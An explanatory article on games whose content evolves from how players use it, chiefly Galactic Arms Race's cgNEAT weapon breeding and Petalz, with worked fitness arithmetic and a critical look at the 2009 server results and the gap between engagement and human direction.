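# Implicit human selection: games and other systems whose content evolves according to how people use it

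## How content can evolve from what people do with it

Implicit human selection produces new content, such as weapons for a video game or flowers for a virtual garden, from records of what people do with existing content. A program tracks which items people use, keep, display or trade, so nobody has to rate them. It then makes altered copies of the favoured items and puts the copies where people will find them. The main examples are two games from university research. Galactic Arms Race (2009), a space shooter, creates new guns from the ones players fire most. In Petalz (2012), players breed, show off and sell flowers. Web pages, commercial game platforms and chatbots have since come to depend on similar records, often with a lot of money at stake.

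The method combines the evolutionary algorithm, a search technique from computer science, with the inference that a person's behaviour toward a thing is evidence of what they think of it. Designers of information systems were already making this inference in the 1990s.

### The evolutionary loop

An evolutionary algorithm repeatedly makes varied copies of existing items, favouring some over others. *The search-based approach*, a textbook chapter by Togelius and Shaker on generating game content, describes a version that fits into 10 to 20 lines of code. The program starts with a population of, say, 100 items, which can be entirely random. It gives each item a fitness score, which sets its chance of being copied. It then sorts the items by fitness, discards the worst 50, and copies each survivor once. It mutates the copies by changing each slightly at random, then returns to the scoring step.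 Each pass through this loop is a generation. The program stops when an item scores well enough or after a set number of generations.

None of these steps requires knowing how to design a good gun. Mutation supplies variety, and fitness determines which variants leave descendants. The loop can start from worthless random items because, as Togelius and Shaker point out, some will be less worthless than others. Every item also has a lineage, the chain of ancestors it descends from. Since a copy inherits nearly everything from its parent, a choice someone made in the third generation can still be visible in the thirtieth.

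Mutation usually acts on a compact description of the item. *Search-Based Procedural Content Generation* (Togelius, Yannakakis and colleagues, 2011), the standard taxonomy of the field, borrows two terms from biology, calling the description the genotype and the finished item the phenotype. A good genotype has what the paper calls high locality, which means that a small change to the genotype makes, on average, a small change to the phenotype. A random-number seed has no locality. Two neighbouring seeds can produce mazes with nothing in common, so the offspring of a good maze is no more likely to be good than any other maze, and the search does no better than guessing.

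### How a flower or a weapon can mutate

Galactic Arms Race and Petalz both use a genotype called a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small neural network that turns coordinates into a pattern. Stanley introduced the idea in *Exploiting Regularity Without Development* (2006) and later helped to create Galactic Arms Race. To draw a picture, a program feeds the network the x and y coordinates of each point and reads off a brightness or colour. Each node in the network applies a simple mathematical function to a weighted sum of its inputs. A Gaussian (the bell curve) gives symmetry, a sine wave gives repetition, and feeding one into the other gives patterns with both.

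As a simple example of mutation, suppose x and y run from −1 to 1 and the brightness at each point is exp(−(2x)²). The picture is a bright vertical band that fades equally to left and right. If a mutation raises the weight on x from 2 to 4, the band becomes half as wide. If a later mutation adds a sine node, so that the brightness is exp(−(4x)²) + 0.5 sin(20y), half a dozen horizontal stripes appear across the picture, but the band and the mirror symmetry remain. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026), which rebuilds an earlier website for evolving pictures, also feeds each point's distance from the centre into the network, which makes radial patterns such as flowers easy to produce. In a weapon, the network controls moving particles, so a changed weight can bend a shot or alter its spread.

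The procedure that makes these changes is NEAT, short for NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies. It begins with minimal networks that have no intermediate nodes and differ only in their random weights, then adds nodes and connections over the generations. Each new piece of network receives a serial number, which its descendants inherit, and the numbers let the program line up two networks of different shapes when it crosses them. Broad features therefore tend to come early and refinements later. (Galactic Arms Race runs a variant, cgNEAT, in which players' use of a weapon sets its fitness.)

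### When a person supplies the fitness

The remaining piece is the fitness number, which is the hard part for creative work. A formula can reward a weapon's firing rate, and a simulated player can test whether a maze has a way out, but nobody has a dependable formula for fun. Togelius, Yannakakis and colleagues call the design of fitness functions ill-posed, because the designer must first decide what to optimise and then find a way to write it down.

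Interactive evolution replaces the formula with people's judgments or actions. *Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (Takagi, 2001), a survey of about 250 papers, traces the practice to the biologist Richard Dawkins, whose 1986 "biomorph" program bred insect-like line drawings. Dawkins picked the drawings he liked, and the program mutated the number and angles of their branches. By 2000 researchers had tried the same approach on music, hearing aids and the lighting of computer graphics. In the lighting experiments, interactive evolution significantly helped people with little or no experience of lighting design. It had no significant effect for experienced designers, who already knew how to get what they wanted.

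Takagi names human fatigue as the biggest remaining problem of the field and puts the usual limit at 10 or 20 generations. The population also has to be small, because the candidates must fit on one screen or, if they are sounds, in the listener's memory. He adds that a few generations can be enough, because a search for something pleasing only has to reach a satisfactory region, while an engineering problem may have a single best point. That is a fair point about choosing a picture, but it helps less with a game that needs new content for as long as people play it.

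Fatigue remains a problem. Miyazaki, Arita and Suzuki (2026), in *An evolutionary model of animats with VLM-based subjective evaluation*, asked nine students to evolve simulated soft-bodied creatures by choosing which of two moved more "adorably", "weirdly" or "solemnly". Each student made 600 choices, 30 per generation for 20 generations. Most reported that the repetition was a burden, and their concentration tended to fall, although they generally found the task interesting. The experiment also tested a possible substitute for the students, a vision-language model (an AI system that takes both images and text). On the first generation's pairs, its choices matched the students' 62% of the time for "weirdly", 56% for "solemnly" and 43% for "adorably", where chance would give 50%. These figures are rough because only three students judged each word, and the creatures evolved under human and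 model selection still looked broadly similar. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* also uses such models in place of human selectors.

Replacing human judges with a machine avoids fatigue, but it doesn't help if the aim is for people to steer evolution. One alternative is to divide the work among many people, as the original picture-breeding website, Picbreeder, did by letting each visitor continue from images that others had published. Another is to infer people's judgments from what they are already doing instead of asking for them.

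### Asking and watching

The 2011 taxonomy distinguishes between collecting evidence explicitly, through questionnaires or spoken responses, and collecting it implicitly, by measuring such things as how often or how long a player chooses to interact with a piece of content, when the player quits, or how hard the player presses the buttons. Selection can be divided the same way. In explicit selection, a person knowingly rates items or picks the parents of the next generation, while in implicit selection, the system infers which items to copy from what people do for other reasons. A usage signal is a recorded act, such as firing, buying or returning, that serves as evidence for implicit selection.

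Togelius, Yannakakis and colleagues warn that explicit questions can interrupt play unless the designer integrates them well into the game, and that implicit data are often noisy, inaccurate, coarse or delayed. Togelius and Shaker add that implicit data rest on assumptions, whereas asking players gives a reliable and accurate estimate of their experience. More data will average out noise but will not correct a wrong assumption. In an evolutionary algorithm, the resulting errors carry forward because each generation starts from the content selected in the previous one.

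In *Automatic Content Generation in the Galactic Arms Race Video Game*, Hastings, Guha and Stanley (2009) assume that players enjoy the content they use often, and that players will discard or not use content they are unhappy with. They considered asking players what they like, but rejected the idea because constant questions would disrupt the game.

Asking people what they prefer and watching what they do are harder to tell apart in a game than in a laboratory, because a designer can make choosing part of the fun. *PCG-Based Game Design Patterns* (Cook, Eladhari and colleagues, 2016) describes a pattern in which the player filters generated content, and gives the example of Petalz, where players select which flowers to breed together. A Petalz player who crosses two flowers knows that offspring will follow, so the selection is explicit even without a questionnaire. If the same player keeps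 a flower on display because it fills a gap on the balcony, and a program later counts that as a vote, the selection is implicit. One game can contain both kinds of selection, and it matters which kind produced a given result.

Both kinds work best on what the taxonomy calls optional content. A player can drop a useless gun and pick up another, and the system can use that choice as evidence about the gun. Necessary content, such as a dungeon that every player must cross, has to work the first time. The time players spend in it is also poor evidence of its quality, because they have to cross it whether or not it is good.

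### Using, keeping and sharing

Some usage signals deserve more trust than others, and earlier work on recommending documents offers a way to sort them. Oard and Kim wanted to make recommendations without asking readers to grade documents, because the effort of grading discourages people from doing it. *Implicit Feedback for Recommender Systems*, their 1998 paper, sorts observable behaviour into examination (opening a document, spending time on it, coming back to it), retention (saving, bookmarking, printing, deleting) and reference (forwarding, replying, quoting, linking). In a game, these correspond fairly closely to using an item, keeping it and sharing it.

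Use is the signal that takes people the least extra effort to give. A player in the middle of a fight is going to fire something, so firing a particular gun only means not firing another. This makes the signal plentiful but each instance weak, since it may reflect enjoyment, habit, effectiveness or the lack of an alternative. It can still be good evidence in bulk. In *Modeling Information Content Using Observable Behavior*, a later refinement of their scheme, Oard and Kim grant that implicit feedback may be only indirectly related to what a person thinks of a document, but argue that its quantity might give it more impact than explicit ratings. They cite a six-week study of eight people reading internet discussion groups, in which treating every message that someone read for more than 20 seconds as relevant picked out the relevant messages better than relying on the ones the reader had rated.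 Eight people is a very small sample, and the readers were free to skip messages, whereas a player under attack has to fire something.

Keeping one item means giving up another only when space is limited. If a player has room for three weapons, the choice of which to keep reveals a fair amount about how the player ranks them. If storage is unlimited, an item may survive because nobody bothered to throw it out. Deletion is then the more informative act, as Oard and Kim noted of e-mail. Keeping can also reveal value that use does not. In another study they cite, every journal article that readers printed was relevant, although the readers had spent only a short time on many of them. A player might likewise treasure a weapon but save it for special occasions, so a count of shots would rank it near the bottom.

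Sharing takes effort and usually has an audience, so someone who displays a flower or gives it to a friend risks a little of their reputation. But they may share it because they think others will like it, as a joke, or to return a favour, rather than because they like it themselves. People can also sell an item without liking it. Buying is better evidence, and Oard and Kim call it extremely strong evidence of value where people pay per item. They were less sure how to classify it, listing purchase under examination in their first scheme and under retention in their second. Buyers usually pay before they have spent much time with an item, so a sale records what they expected of it.

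Oard and Kim list privacy and informed consent among the unsolved problems of their approach, and ask how to explain to users what happens to the observations of their behavior. In an evolving game, what players know also affects whether their use counts as choice, since a player who doesn't know that firing a gun breeds more like it has not chosen the new guns in any ordinary sense.

### Direction and engagement

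Hastings, Guha and Stanley give two reasons for evolving a game's content from how players use it. One is that the weapons will come to suit the players' tastes. The other is that players who keep finding new content will stay engaged for longer. These are different goals, although they are compatible in the paper and may well coincide in a good game.

Human direction means that content changes in ways the people selecting it would endorse if they saw the effect of their acts. Engagement optimization means that content changes so as to raise time spent, return visits or spending, whether or not people endorse the result. Suppose a wave of fast enemies makes one dull, wide-spraying gun the only sensible weapon. A player fires it constantly because the enemies demand it, and does not like it. A program that takes shots fired as fitness will breed more dull, wide-spraying guns. If the player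 stays to finish the fight, the session looks like a success by the standard of engagement, and the record of shots is the same one that a beloved gun would have left. Shown the new guns and told where they came from, the player might well say that this was never the idea. (Or might not: some people like winning more than they like variety, and would endorse anything that helps them win.)

Game Developer's *Water Finds a Crack* (2011), a column by a designer from the *Civilization* series, argues that players given the opportunity will "optimize the fun out of a game". In *Morrowind*, a role-playing game that rewards repeating any activity, people ran into walls for hours to raise their Athletics skill. In *Civilization 3*, they planted forests only to chop them down, because each felled forest sped up production in the nearest city. The column describes this work as mind-numbing and says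 that many players couldn't stop themselves, but a system that treated usage as a sign of enthusiasm would have counted all of it as enthusiasm.

These anecdotes come from games whose content didn't evolve, so they show only that the error is possible. How often it occurs depends on which acts a system counts, what people give up to perform them, and what alternatives they had at the time. When a system treats firing, keeping, selling or clicking as a vote, does the content evolve toward what people would choose if they could see the results, or only toward whatever keeps them doing these things?

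## Galactic Arms Race: how firing a weapon breeds new ones

Galactic Arms Race is a space shooter for up to 32 players. Each player pilots a ship, fights aliens and pirates, earns money and experience, and looks for better guns. A team of nine, mostly students, spent over a year building the game and released it as a free download on June 2, 2009. The developers bred some guns beforehand, but the program makes most of the game's guns during play.

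Hastings and colleagues use the term "collaborative content evolution" for breeding new content from what players use. Their algorithm, cgNEAT, also runs in the single-player game, but they regard only the multiplayer version as true collaborative content evolution, because the guns of all online players form one breeding population. Each player's computer collects usage statistics and sends them to a server, which breeds new guns and distributes them.

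### How a network steers a shot

A gun in this game fires a spray of particles, and its CPPN steers each one separately. In every frame, the program gives the network the particle's sideways and forward position relative to where it left the ship, its distance from that spot, and a constant. The network returns the particle's sideways and forward velocity for that frame and its red, green and blue colour values. There is no input for height because the game takes place on a flat plane.

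Since velocity depends on position, a shot can change course in flight. If a particle's forward velocity is constant and its sideways velocity is the sine of how far forward it has travelled, it will weave from side to side. A mutation that doubles the weight on forward position will make the bends come twice as often. Hastings and colleagues show a comparable case from the game. A fourth-generation gun fired a wavy blue pattern. Its offspring, which had a new connection and some altered weights, fired a tighter pattern in yellow. In the sixth generation only the weights changed, and the pattern looked much like the fourth-generation gun's, but tighter.

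The network has no output for power, so all evolved guns fire the same number of particles with the same strength. One gun can be better than another only because of the pattern and speed of its spray. A slow, wide spray is good for blocking incoming fire, while a fast, narrow one is good for hitting distant targets. Hastings and colleagues conclude that there is no single ranking of guns from worst to best.

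Fixing the strength also removes the most obvious way for selection to go wrong. After Stanley announced the game on the news site Slashdot in *Experimental Video Game Evolves Its Own Content* (2009), one reader predicted that every gun would end up as a super-shotgun obliterating every enemy within two miles. Evolution can't produce that gun here, though it might still find a pattern that beats the others in most fights. But the fixed strength also rules out a gun that one player wanted. In MetaFilter's *The Galactic Arms Race* (2009), a discussion among people trying the game, the player wished for guns with real trade-offs, such as one that fires at an awkward angle but does monstrous damage.

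### From a drop to a parent

New guns appear when a player destroys an enemy station or a powerful creature called a space blob. Each gun floats in space, emitting a miniature spray that behaves exactly as the real weapon would. A ship has only three weapon slots, so taking a new gun means dropping an old one. The preview lets players see what they would be getting before they choose.

In cgNEAT, a new gun joins the population and can reproduce only once a player picks it up, and it leaves when the player drops it. A standard evolutionary algorithm instead adds offspring to the population immediately and removes the items with the lowest fitness. Fitness in cgNEAT affects only how many offspring a gun is likely to have while it is in the population. A gun that a player keeps but never fires therefore stays in the population but has almost no offspring.

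The process has no separate rounds, since guns can join or leave the population at any moment. The population ranges from three guns for a lone player to 96 on a full server. Hastings and Stanley (2010) specify in *Interactive Genetic Engineering of Evolved Video Game Content* that the multiplayer game draws on the weapons of players who are online at the same time, so anyone who logs off takes their guns out of the breeding population until they return.

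Ordinary NEAT also sorts its networks into species, which protects new structures that don't yet work well from competition with very different ones. Hastings and colleagues leave this out, reasoning that the variety of guns will reflect the variety of players' preferences. That seems reasonable on a busy server. But a lone player has one set of preferences and three slots, and they concede that evolution in the single-player game is "to some extent greedy", meaning that it tends to favor whatever looks best at the moment. They add that a lone player still judges far more than three guns, because the player decides whether to take each gun after previewing it.

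### Firing, fitness and the roulette wheel

While a player fires a gun, its fitness rises at a constant rate, and the fitness of that player's other guns falls at the same rate. Fitness always stays between 1 and 1,000. A MetaFilter commenter who looked at the game's weapons screen described the rule as a fixed budget of points for each ship and said each shot moves a point from one gun to another. The published rule is slightly harsher, because both idle guns lose fitness while only the fired gun gains it.

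When a new gun is due, there is an 80% chance that the program will copy and mutate a gun from the population, selected with probability proportional to its fitness. There is a 10% chance that the new gun will come from a pool chosen by the designers, and a 10% chance that it will be a random network with one to four hidden nodes. Although cgNEAT allows two parents to be crossed, each gun bred from the population in Galactic Arms Race has only one parent. The game never releases the same offspring twice. The Steam store page for the later commercial version advertises that the game elaborates on popular weapons rather than simply bringing them back.

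If a single player's guns have fitness 600, 150 and 50, the total is 800, and the chance that the next drop descends from the first gun is 0.8 × 600/800, or 60%. If a second player joins with guns at 900, 80 and 20, the total rises to 1,800 and the first gun's chance falls to 0.8 × 600/1,800, or about 27%, even though its owner has done nothing differently.

| Source of the next drop | Fitness | First player alone | Both players online |
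|---|---|---|---|
| First player's guns | 600 | 60% | 26.7% |
| | 150 | 15% | 6.7% |
| | 50 | 5% | 2.2% |
| Second player's guns | 900 | – | 40% |
| | 80 | – | 3.6% |
| | 20 | – | 0.9% |
| Designers' pool | – | 10% | 10% |
| Random network | – | 10% | 10% |

These figures assume that both players have replaced their starting guns. Starting guns follow a different rule, which gives the designers more influence than the table indicates.

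### The pools and the designers' control

New players begin with guns from the starter pool, which shoot in a straight line, because the developers wanted beginners to have a working weapon and a random network might not produce one. Starter guns earn fitness and take up space on the wheel, but they cannot reproduce. If the wheel stops on one, the program supplies a gun from the spawning pool instead. This is the designers' 10% pool, a varied collection of good weapons that they evolved themselves. A lone beginner who holds only starter guns will therefore find a spawning-pool gun 90% of the time and a random one the other 10%. On a server, every beginner firing a starter gun increases the spawning pool's share for everybody.

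The pool also has a lasting influence because each bred gun has one parent, so every lineage begins with either a pool gun or a random network. In the early hours of a new server, it will usually be a pool gun, and players then choose which of the developers' families spread. Hastings and colleagues include the pool partly because a new game has no record of players' preferences, and partly so that good types of gun from the past can reappear.

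The game saves in an archive pool any gun that its owner has fired more than 800 times. Designers can study these guns, move them into the spawning pool, or give them to computer-controlled enemies. Only designers can take guns out of the archive, so a once-popular type that everyone has dropped will not return from it automatically.

Designers can also change the odds on the wheel and decide what can evolve at all. The first release pushed every particle forward, so no gun could shoot backwards. The developers later removed this force because they found backward-moving particles could make compelling patterns, such as hurricanes. On MetaFilter, one commenter thought a free-form game would have too many guns that shot at weird angles or blew up the player's own ship. Another wanted the system left completely unconstrained, even if that damaged the game.

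Hastings and colleagues acknowledge that some designers will see even this arrangement as a risky loss of control. They also say it would suit linear story games badly, because these may need the player to have a particular weapon at a particular time. In Galactic Arms Race, the designers firmly control what kinds of gun are possible and what beginners find, but they have much less control over which patterns spread once players hold evolved guns.

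### Heavy guns and heavy players

Hastings and colleagues added the decay and the limits to address two problems. Some guns, such as those that put up a wall of particles to block incoming fire, need more shots than others to be effective. People who play a lot also fire more shots. If the game simply counted shots, these guns and players would dominate evolution.

The decay makes room for new favourites, because an old one loses its lead when its owner switches to another gun. It does much less to offset the advantage of guns that need a lot of firing. Suppose a shot is worth one point and all three of a player's guns start at 300. In each fight, the player fires ten shots from a wall gun for protection and four from a precise gun to make the kill. After 50 fights, the wall gun has gained 500 points and lost 200, leaving it at 600. The precise gun has gained 200 and lost 500, leaving it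 at the minimum of 1, as is the third gun, which the player never fired. The wall gun will now be the parent of nearly 80% of a lone player's drops, and the precise gun of about 0.1%. A plain count of shots would have given them 57% and 23%. On these assumptions, the decay makes the problem worse within a single ship. To solve it, the game would have to count something other than shots, such as the number of fights in which the player used each gun.

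The cap works better against heavy players, though it only reduces their influence and doesn't make it equal to other players'. If a veteran has one gun at the cap of 1,000 and two at 1, and a newcomer has earned 100 points on evolved guns, the newcomer's guns will be the parents of about 7% of drops. Without the cap, if the veteran's favourite had climbed to 20,000, that figure would be 0.4%. Even with the cap, the veteran's favourite is the parent of 73% of drops. Once the newcomer also has a gun at the cap, the two players have equal weight while both are online. But the cap doesn't offset differences in playing time, and someone who plays six hours a day has guns available as parents for six times as long as someone who plays for one.

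The rule also favours loyalty to one gun. If firing raises one gun by a point and lowers the other two by a point each, a gun gains in the long run only when it accounts for more than half of its owner's shots. A player who divides the shots evenly among three guns will see all three sink toward the minimum, and will have almost no influence beside someone who fires one gun all day. That is an odd result for a game meant to supply variety, since the people who most enjoy switching guns have the least say in which new ones appear. (Under the fixed budget that the MetaFilter commenter described, they would keep their share, so this depends on the published rule being exact.)

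Hastings and colleagues consider it an advantage that cgNEAT doesn't depend on why players fire a weapon, because designers then don't have to agree in advance on whether players care more about how a gun looks or how well it fights. In their view, players who prefer beauty to power will use the beautiful guns, and the game will make more of them. This is true only as long as the fighting allows players to choose guns for their looks.

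### Does copying popular guns balance the game?

Hastings and colleagues also claim that cgNEAT balances the game automatically, because variants of a gun that gives one player an unfair edge become available to other players in proportion to its use. They compare this to arms races in nature, in which each side's advance provokes a response from the other.

One difficulty is that a good gun may spread slowly. Fitness measures how much players fire a gun, not how well it works, so an unbeatable gun is no fitter than a mediocre one fired just as often. If one player on a full server has an unbeatable gun with a fitness of 1,000 and two idle guns with a fitness of 1 each, while the other 31 players each have guns totalling 800, only about 3% of drops will descend from the unbeatable gun. Each of these will be a mutant that may have lost what made its parent so good, and the owner of the original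 may be the one who finds it.

If the variants do catch on, their spread reinforces itself. Suppose eight of the 32 players come to favour one, each with a gun at 1,000 points and the other two at 1, while everyone else stays at 800 points. About 24% of drops will then descend from those eight guns, which gives more players the chance to take one, and the share can rise again. The players are now more evenly matched, but a balanced game can still be dull if everyone carries the same gun. Designers usually also want many different guns to be worth carrying, and copying guns in proportion to their use tends to work against that. One reader of Stanley's Slashdot announcement expected a single perfect setup with everything else worthless, as in other online games, and another expected players to end up with much the same things.

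Something else has to push the other way. Counter-weapons might, if a wide, slow spray stops the dominant gun's shots and gives players a reason to pick it up. The mix of guns could then keep turning over, much as in rock-paper-scissors. This requires opponents who adapt, however. Human opponents do, but the aliens follow scripted behaviour. (Giving them popular guns from the archive, as the algorithm allows, would supply some of the missing pressure.)

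Boredom might also keep any one gun from dominating. According to *Galactic Arms Race*, a 2011 description of the game on GameDev.net, the goal is not to find the best gun ever, because players eventually get bored of even the best guns. That is plausible, but without strong boredom or effective counter-weapons, the balance claim fails, because the copying rule by itself favours whatever is already popular. Hastings and colleagues proposed an experiment on how much players value novelty, in which people would rate guns that came from normal evolution, random generation, or a search that rewards only novelty, but they left it for future work.

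### Whose tastes a new gun reflects

Hastings and colleagues say that the new guns in a shared population are not an average of everyone's preferences, and in one sense they are clearly right. If one player loves narrow beams and another loves wide fans, an average would be a medium spray that neither wants. The wheel picks a single parent each time, so it produces some beams and some fans. A taste that accounts for a tenth of the fitness on the server will account for 8% of the drops, whereas a majority vote would give it none.

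Each player's influence still shrinks as others join, because the wheel pools everyone's fitness regardless of who earned the drop. In the example above, the first player's guns are the parents of 80% of drops when that player is alone and 36% after the second player joins. On a full server where everyone's guns have the same total fitness, the figure is 2.5%, so most of what a player finds there reflects strangers' tastes. Players who join a full server give up firm control over a narrow range of guns for a much wider range that their own firing barely affects. They can still look at the preview and leave a stranger's gun where it is, which may matter more than what they fire.

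The wheel can support several trends at once, but each needs a player online to keep it going, so unusual ones die out easily. If only one person online likes spirals, spiral guns stop breeding whenever that person logs off. They also stop if that person swaps out their last spiral gun, unless another appears from the spawning pool, a random network or a mutation.

### What players need to know

Players don't need to know that they are breeding guns. Hastings and colleagues say this distinguishes cgNEAT from ordinary interactive evolution. The developers also explain on their *Research* page for Galactic Arms Race that players contribute to evolution by using or discarding weapons and need not understand the process. It is harder to say whether steering evolution unknowingly counts as human direction.

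The game makes the process visible to players, though. The original weapons screen displays each gun's fitness, the number of shots fired and a slowly rotating picture of its network. Galactic Arms Race's *client help*, the manual for a later version, describes a menu that shows how a gun evolved from earlier ones, including guns that had belonged to other players. That version also has a Weapons Lab, where players can adjust a gun's network by hand. The game's story also mentions scientists who suspect that the weapons can evolve.

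The MetaFilter commenter who described the budget of fitness points had also noticed that using a spread gun and destroying enemy stations brought variations on the spread gun. A player who knows this can fire a favourite gun into empty space just to breed more like it, because guns gain fitness from being fired, whether or not they hit anything. That player is selecting explicitly, while another on the same server who fires only to stay alive is selecting implicitly. Both players' guns gain fitness at the same rate.

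## What players' use selected for in Galactic Arms Race and a smaller game

Hastings and colleagues tested Galactic Arms Race twice, first with people playing alone and then on a public server. In both tests, players found and used a wide variety of bred guns. Neither test had a comparison group that played with random guns or a fixed set, so it is harder to tell how much of this success came from breeding the guns players fired.

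### Guns bred by one player

Before the public release, more than twenty testers played the single-player game for at least an hour each. Hastings and colleagues present the results as a gallery of guns, with names they chose themselves. The tunnelmaker, from the second generation of its lineage, lays a line of particles along each side of the ship. The corkscrew, from the third generation, fires a pattern that starts wide enough to block enemy shots, then narrows to concentrate its damage farther away. The wallmaker, from the fourteenth, builds a wall of particles in front of the ship, and the blue ladder, from the forty-second, sends out a broad wave that can swivel around asteroids. Many of the guns were unlike anything the developers had seen or imagined.

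The best evidence that selection worked is one player's history. This player often fired a gun with a spreading pattern, and new variations on it appeared later. Another spread gun fired two slow outer shots and a fast inner one, and the difference in speed was greater in its descendants. This is how the method is meant to work, but the developers chose these examples and don't report how many testers had a similar experience. The tunnelmaker is also weak evidence for evolution, since a gun that is two generations old probably got most of its design from the gun that founded its lineage.

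### Two months on a public server

The official server opened on June 2, 2009. Hastings and colleagues report that by July 30 it had 1,007 valid accounts. Nearly three quarters of them had passed level 20, which took at least two or three hours. The game had produced 379,081 guns, or about 376 per account. Players had picked up 132,722 of these (35%) and fired 23.7 million shots.

The paper counts all 379,081 guns as evolved, but notes that about a tenth came from the designers' spawning pool. Another tenth should have been random networks, by the game's published odds, so at most about 300,000 were bred from guns that players were carrying.

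Hastings and colleagues take the 35% as a sign that players judged guns by their previews, and that about a third of the guns were attractive enough to take. The first conclusion is convincing, since players who left two thirds of the guns behind were clearly being selective. The second is less so, because players could also take a gun they didn't want and exchange it for a starter gun and a few credits. Hastings and Stanley later gave players another reason to collect bad guns by letting them trade those guns in for the right to modify good ones.

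Players didn't use most of the guns they picked up for long. On average, a gun fired 178 shots, enough for about 11 kills at the server's average of 16 shots per kill. Only 5,209 guns passed the archive's threshold of 800 shots. Out of every hundred guns the game produced, players picked up 35 and used one or two heavily.

The average gun in the population was 16 generations into its lineage, and the longest lineage had reached 98. According to Takagi, a person judging items one screen at a time can usually manage 10 or 20 generations at most. Spreading the judging over many people and building it into play got well past that limit. But the generation numbers show only how long copying has gone on, and they would have climbed in the same way if the game had chosen parents at random from the guns that players carried.

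### Trends and fads

From the archives, Hastings and colleagues picked out nine styles of gun that were popular with many players.

| Style | What it fires | Use in a fight | Generations of the guns pictured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fork | Very wide triple shot | Hitting crowds and fast enemies | 2, 3, 5 |
| Goop | Slow clouds of particles | Blocking shots, dropping mines while fleeing | 6, 7, 13 |
| Multispeed | Fast inner shot, slow outer ones | Attack and defence at once | 4, 7, 12 |
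| Plasma | Erratic bursts | Blocking, and hard to dodge | 11, 12, 18 |
| Shield | Particles all around the ship | Defence | 9, 17, 38 |
| Spread | Tight stream that widens | Heavy damage nearby, easier hits far away | 3, 3, 4 |
| Squiggle | Multicoloured curves like handwriting | None given | 21, 22, 36 |
| Vortex | Spinning, cyclone-like patterns | Hitting enemies and blocking shots | 3, 50, 51 |
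| Wall | Wall of particles in front of the ship | Defence | 9, 13, 27 |

Guns of the same style did not always share ancestors. If several unrelated lineages evolved into wall guns, players probably had a common reason to favour walls, whereas a single large family of wall guns might have spread by luck. The lineages may have started from similar guns in the designers' pool, though, which would weaken this evidence. Most mutations changed a gun only slightly, but occasionally a new node or connection changed it enough to start a trend. Guns that fired very slowly, or directly to the left, attracted few users and never became trends.

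Hastings and colleagues also report that styles rose and fell like fads, and conclude that the system may be valuable mainly for offering new alternatives rather than for finding the best gun. They don't say when each style was popular or how many guns belonged to it. Either boredom or a change in who was playing would produce fads. The Slashdot article brought in many new players on July 8, three weeks before the snapshot, and a style can fade because the people who like it stop logging in. To tell these explanations apart, one would have to follow individual players and see whether they abandoned a style while guns of that kind were still available.

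The server separately saved every gun that had killed another player. These 1,662 guns were as varied as the rest, but they more often fired a particle that flew a fixed distance and then stopped, leaving a hazard for other ships. The paper calls the difference significant but gives no numbers. A single account made about an eighth of the kills of other players (1,147 of 9,038), so one player could have had a large effect on this archive.

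Those 9,038 kills were only 0.6% of the 1.47 million on the server. This weakens the claim that the game balances itself, because self-balancing needs opponents who adapt. Kills are an imperfect measure of how people spent their time, but players seem to have chosen guns mostly for fighting scripted aliens and pirates.

### Starter guns as a control

Hastings and colleagues treat the straight-shooting starter guns as an experimental control. Players made 22,935 kills with starter guns, roughly 1.5% of the total. Players above level 50 held 1,641 guns, only 70 of them starters, even though the game paid them to exchange evolved guns for starters. Hastings and colleagues infer that players preferred evolved guns. That seems right, because the average account made about 23 kills with starter guns and more than 1,400 with others, which suggests that people replaced their starters early and seldom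 went back.

However, a gun that shoots in a straight line is easy to improve on. Suppose every new gun were random, and only one in a hundred were better than a starter gun. A player who saw 376 guns would still find about four better ones, enough to fill all three weapon slots. Starter guns would almost disappear from the server without any evolution. The comparison also counts guns from the designers' pool as evolved.

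Kills are also an imperfect measure of preference because they depend on how well a gun works as well as on how much its owner likes it. If evolved guns needed half as many shots per kill as starter guns, starters would have fired about 3% of all shots while making 1.5% of the kills. The paper doesn't report how many shots each kind of gun fired, which would have been a better measure of preference than kills.

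The server already contained a better control. About a tenth of new guns were random and at least another tenth came from the designers' pool, and players found them the same way they found the offspring of popular guns. If players picked up and fired the offspring more often than the random guns, that would be good evidence that descent from a popular gun makes a gun more appealing. Comparing the offspring with the pool guns would show whether the players' breeding improved on the designers'. The paper gives only a single pickup rate for all guns combined.

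Even a good result here would not show which of the players' choices mattered. A gun can become a parent only after someone picks it up, so players would shape evolution by picking up and dropping guns even if the game ignored firing. To measure what firing adds, researchers would have to run some servers where every carried gun has an equal chance of becoming a parent.

### Would evolved guns keep people playing?

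Hastings and colleagues hope that a constant supply of new content will keep players engaged for longer. The hours people played show that many found the game worth playing, but there is no figure for how long they would have played with ordinary guns. Some players came because they had read about a game that evolves its own weapons, so they may have been unusually interested in that feature.

The paper proposes two ways to test the idea. The first is to release two versions of a game, one with fixed, hand-made content and one with evolved content. The second is to give each account a hidden flag that determines which kind of content the player receives. The researchers could then check whether the types of weapons players find are related to how long they stay interested.

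The hidden flag is the better design if the game assigns it at random, because both groups can then play at the same time and under the same conditions. On a shared server, though, players limited to fixed guns would see others using much stranger ones. They might quit out of envy or because they kept losing, which would make evolved content seem to hold attention better than it does. Putting the two groups on separate servers would avoid this.

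Both designs also compare a limited set of guns with an endless supply. If players with the endless supply stayed longer, it might be only because their guns kept changing, and not because the guns descended from popular ones. A third group with an endless supply of random guns would settle this. Hastings and colleagues include random guns in their proposed experiment on novelty, but that experiment measures how players rate their guns rather than how long they play.

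Later sources don't fill the gap. Hastings and Stanley repeat the main figures from 2009, show examples of guns that players had modified, and leave the evaluation of that feature to further testing. The commercial version of *Galactic Arms Race* came out on Steam, an online game store, on June 5, 2014. Its store page describes automated content generation as a key objective of the experiment but gives no results. The page shows a "Mixed" rating from 16 reviews.

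The tracking site SteamDB lists a peak of 237 simultaneous players for *Galactic Arms Race*, on March 27, 2017, and a later count of zero. Estimates of the number of owners range from about 7,700 to 458,300, so they are almost useless. A small game can fail to find an audience for many reasons, so these figures don't show that players found the evolved guns boring. Stanley told Game Developer (2010) that evolution on a server could continue for months or years, but a practical weakness of the method is that it only works while people keep playing.

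### Beauty or power

Hastings and colleagues suggest that many designers assume players care most about how well a gun fights, but that players may sometimes choose looks over power. They see no need to find out which matters more, because cgNEAT will breed more of whatever players use. They say implicit selection can therefore "transcend tricky philosophical design questions".

In an interview with Game Developer, Stanley said that cgNEAT tracks which weapons people like by observing which ones they fire most. But the weapons players fire most are the ones they like most only if they are free to fire what they like. The record of shots also doesn't show whether players preferred beauty or power, and the program may end up amplifying something they didn't prefer at all. Counting shots may still be enough for a designer who only wants guns that people will use.

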